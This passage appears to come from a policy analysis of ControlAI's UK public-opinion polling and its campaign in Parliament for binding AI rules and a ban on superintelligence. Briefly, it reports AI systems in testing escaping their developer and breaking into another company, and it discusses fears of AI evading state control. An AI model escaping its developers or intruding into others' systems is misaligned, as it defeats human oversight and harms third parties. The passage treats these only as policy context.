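Testing, liability and monitoring still have majority support when the question format changes, but the majorities are smaller. It would be wrong to tell a minister that four in five voters demand liability for AI companies, when perhaps two in three choose it from a list. The finding of low trust in tech companies is more consistent across surveys. In ControlAI's polling, 9% trust chief executives, which is close to the 10% in *UK Compass* who would let companies manage safety voluntarily, though the questions are different.

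There is no such match for the ban on smarter-than-human AI. The nearest evidence is again from Dupont and colleagues, who found that only 21% of people thought it was a good idea to try to create a superintelligence. Their survey covered more than 2,000 UK adults, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024). ITIF is an American technology think tank and hardly an ally of ControlAI, which makes the figure more persuasive. Respondents were also more fearful than hopeful. Most (70%) expected a superintelligence to be used to create new weapons, while 27% expected it to speed up economic growth radically. But people can think something is a bad idea without wanting a law against it.

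The same survey suggests that ControlAI's 73% for stopping the "quick development" of superintelligence may include many people who were content with the speed at which AI was already moving. Dupont and colleagues asked whether the development of advanced AI should accelerate, continue at about the current pace or slow down. Only a small minority chose to accelerate, while more than a third chose the current pace and more than a third chose to slow down. Together, the last two groups make up more than two-thirds of the public, which is not far from 73%.

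The 60% figure for a ban therefore rests only on ControlAI's own polls of 2023 and 2025. It could be accurate, and it is believable because other surveys also found people wary of superintelligence. The most useful check would be to give people the main argument for banning smarter-than-human AI and the main argument for allowing it under licence, then make them choose between the two. None of these surveys seems to have done that.

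## How ControlAI used the results to lobby Parliament

ControlAI gave the results exclusively to *TIME*, which published Perrigo's article on 6 February 2025. World leaders and AI executives, including JD Vance, Emmanuel Macron and Sam Altman, were about to meet in Paris for an AI summit. Alongside the poll, ControlAI released a campaign statement signed by 16 British lawmakers from both main parties.

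Miotti used the figures to accuse ministers of "sidelining" their manifesto promises for the sake of growth, and told Perrigo that the British public wanted those promises kept. On its results page, ControlAI called the findings a "public mandate" for "surgical, targeted" rules on the most capable systems.

### What the figures could support

ControlAI has not published any poll question about whether Labour should keep its promise of binding regulation. The closest is about making AISI a regulator. Miotti's claim was still a fair inference, because mandatory AISI testing had 82% support and a law requiring it would have been close to the bill ministers had described.

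The word "surgical" is harder to justify. Miotti wanted rules for only the most powerful models, so that Britain could avoid the sweeping obligations of the EU's AI Act, which many in the industry blame for holding back European technology companies. But ControlAI's descriptions of licensing, legal accountability and proof of safety don't limit them to the most powerful models, so someone worried about chatbots for children could have supported all three. The results would probably look much the same if the public wanted a British version of the EU law.

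The survey covered most of the domestic policies ControlAI wanted Britain to adopt, including a ban on smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which lawmakers sign, is much milder. It begins with the warning from AI scientists and company heads that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

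The statement makes a strong claim about the danger but proposes only a mild remedy. A lawmaker could sign it and be satisfied with a law that merely made the existing testing agreement compulsory, so a signature is not evidence of support for a ban.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement, quotes the manifesto pledge in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) and proposes to fulfil it by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He then cites the 100 or more parliamentarians who back the statement. He quotes the statement accurately, but neither it nor the manifesto includes the ban he proposes.

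### Briefings and signatures

ControlAI's method has five steps, which lgonza lists as cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) gives the fullest account of the first three. García Martínez, a ControlAI policy adviser, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Roughly a third were MPs, a third peers and a third members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

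She wrote to parliamentarians she had never met and kept writing to those who didn't reply. Many found a 45-minute briefing useful because they had few staff and little time to research AI themselves. She showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, since a warning from Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies carries more weight than one from a campaigner. She also compared AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public can use them. Then she asked for support, and one in three agreed.

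That was better than ControlAI had reason to expect. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

| Date | Lawmakers supporting the statement |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | 16 |
| Early December 2025 | Just over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
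| Late July 2026 | More than 125 |

The December figure comes from California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, the July figure from Ahmed, and the May total from lgonza. The May total followed more than 160 meetings and included 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost evenly between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

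García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but signatures were coming in more slowly. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month between the launch and December, then about five a month until May, possibly because it was putting more effort into debates and legislation by then.

Some supporters later campaigned publicly. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former defence secretary argued that Britain's control over its own AI depends on banning superintelligence.

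Members of the public helped too, though less than the briefings did. ControlAI's *How to Help* suggests that supporters email MPs and peers, argue for targeted regulation and offer the group's policy brief. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatories.

lgonza considers the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. However, the conflict of interest that lgonza declares is a close one. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, the group to which lgonza and a co-author belong, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment.

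The comparison is somewhat generous to ControlAI. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 in sixteen months is 94 a year, but only about 70 counting Westminster alone, as Zero Hour's total does. That is still impressive for about three staff working on a subject few MPs knew. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI in less time.

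### The poll in meetings and speeches

García Martínez's 2025 account is the clearest evidence that ControlAI used the poll with parliamentarians. She recommends using polls and press coverage to show that voters care about AI. She says the YouGov poll has "generally been well received", although some policymakers pay more attention to polls than others. She highlights the 87% support for requiring proof of safety and the 79% support for creating a UK AI regulator. She doesn't mention the 60% support for a ban, so in her account the poll is an argument for regulation.

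Neither ControlAI's results page nor Perrigo's article includes the 79% figure. Both give 74% for making AISI a regulator. The higher figure may come from a separate question about a new body, or it may be a mistake. Checking YouGov's tables would resolve this.

Parliamentarians may have responded better to newspaper articles than to the poll. When García Martínez took articles out in a meeting, the parliamentarian usually asked to keep them.

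The poll is hard to find outside the meetings. Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt each opened a House of Lords debate in January 2026, and both thanked ControlAI for its support. But the transcripts, in Hansard (2026) for 8 January and Hansard (2026) for 29 January, contain no reference to this or any other poll of the public. Peers did quote other surveys, including one of AI researchers and one of engineering employers.

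Peers have less reason than MPs to quote voters because they don't face elections. But Sobel, an MP, doesn't mention polling in his LabourList article or in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. In both, he cites the number of parliamentarians who support the campaign. ControlAI may have needed the poll less once it had more than 100 supporters in Parliament.

### Objections in the Lords

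Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Of the twelve peers who spoke in his debate, leaving out the minister, nine are on ControlAI's list of supporters. Hunt's debate, on an international moratorium, was a better test of the idea because only four of its ten speakers are on the list. Among the other six, Lord Strasburger backed a moratorium and five had doubts:

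- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others.
- Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. He wanted a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, including whether to compel companies to open their models to AISI.
- Lord Patel preferred measured regulation in cooperation with other countries, so that research such as work on protein folding could continue.
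- Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, since inquiry and discovery are part of human nature.
- Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first if the West tied its own hands.

Patel's example is consistent with ControlAI's position. AlphaFold, the AI system that solved the protein-folding problem, is the kind of specialised system the campaign statement praises.

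Markham's objection is more serious, although he was arguing against a one-sided moratorium and Hunt had called for an international agreement. Markham also thinks superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. That is doubtful while the most advanced AI depends on scarce chips in massive data centres, which Lord Goldsmith suggested monitoring in the first debate. Markham's case will be stronger if developers learn to use far less computing power.

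Neville-Jones's argument that the US government did not want a deal is the hardest to answer. Hunt replied to such doubts that countries had agreed a nuclear treaty during the Cold War and a chemical weapons ban in the 1990s, but those governments had wanted a deal.

Ministers had more practical reasons for holding back. In the first debate, Lord Leong said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. He doubted that a single AI bill could cover everything, and he warned against "overcorrecting against innovation". Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this would leave the developers of general AI unregulated. Leong answered that the government was still deciding at which level to regulate.

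Baroness Lloyd, replying to Hunt, added that close collaboration with AI companies had let AISI test more than 30 models, and that the government thought this was the best way to proceed. She would not speculate about legislation. A few days later, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence* (2026), the government's position was that it would legislate "where necessary" while keeping the country competitive.

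ControlAI worries that an AI system might escape from its developer before anyone has bought it. Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a bank or a hospital, but it is much less effective against that danger.

### From a statement to a ban

By early 2026 ControlAI was openly asking lawmakers to support a prohibition. García Martínez says this became possible as lawmakers came to understand the problem better. But the campaign's first legislative proposal was narrower. On 18 March Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs tabled NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes these as last-resort powers.

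An MP could support NC12 without believing that superintelligence is possible, which made it a sensible first step. By July Sobel was urging the Lords to take it up in the autumn, so the Commons had evidently not added it to the bill. OpenAI had just revealed that AI systems it was testing had escaped and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Sobel used the incident to argue for a shutdown power and to announce a bill to ban superintelligence.

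He introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI had drafted the bill. The group says it had also presented a full draft bill to No. 10.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* goes much further than the statement. It would make intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill would also ban automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI with material autonomy. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at certain dangerous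 skills, such as breaking into computers without human direction.

The January 2025 survey is a poor guide to what the public would think of the bill. The 63% who opposed AI that could repeatedly improve itself might well support the restriction on automated research, but ControlAI has published no polling on prison sentences. The bill also defines superintelligence as systems that can seriously damage national security because they can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police, rather than as "smarter-than-human" AI. Support for banning systems with those abilities might be well above 60%, while support for jailing researchers could be well below it.

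In his speech to the Commons, Sobel based his argument on security and sovereignty. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him as saying that superintelligence would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

The government had already decided not to support the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The letter is a better measure of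 parliamentary support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the statement, because its signatories asked for a ban.

MPs were due to debate the bill's principles at its second reading on 13 November. There seems to be no published account of a debate that day. Ten Minute Rule bills come after other bills on the schedule and usually run out of time, so MPs probably never reached this one.

Sobel had conceded in PoliticsHome that the bill alone might not deliver an international agreement, but he thought it would force the government to confront the danger. Burnham had already given AI more prominence by appointing an AI minister who would attend cabinet. Baroness Berger, one of ControlAI's supporters, called the appointment significant when she spoke to Ahmed in July. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister also told the Lords that month about a planned bill on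 regulation, but its purpose was economic growth.

### How much the poll contributed

All of this followed the poll, but there is little evidence that the poll caused much of it. ControlAI already had 16 signatures when it published the results, less than three weeks after YouGov finished its fieldwork. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. ControlAI probably won most of them without the poll, unless it showed lawmakers the figures before publication.

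Parliamentarians also became more willing to sign as the poll aged. García Martínez reported one signature for every three lawmakers she met up to May 2025, while lgonza puts the rate at 48.5% a year later. They may have counted differently, but an ageing poll can't easily explain a rise. García Martínez attributes the later growth to introductions from existing supporters, the example of trusted colleagues and emails from constituents. She also cites the harm done by deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, both outside ControlAI's control.

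lgonza doesn't credit the poll either. This is a little odd, because the same assessment counts a YouGov poll showing 61% support for an EU referendum among the advantages of the People's Pledge. ControlAI's poll may well have helped in a similar way, by reassuring nervous MPs that their constituents would not think them eccentric. To find out, ControlAI could have shown the figures in some briefings, left them out of others, and compared how many people signed. It doesn't seem to have tried this.

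There is even less sign that the poll influenced ministers. ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, while AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. lgonza counts about one such meeting for ControlAI. AI gained its place in cabinet under a new prime minister, and the government was exploring narrower security measures weeks after an AI system had broken into another company. The change of leader and the break-in are more likely to have prompted these steps than a survey from January 2025.
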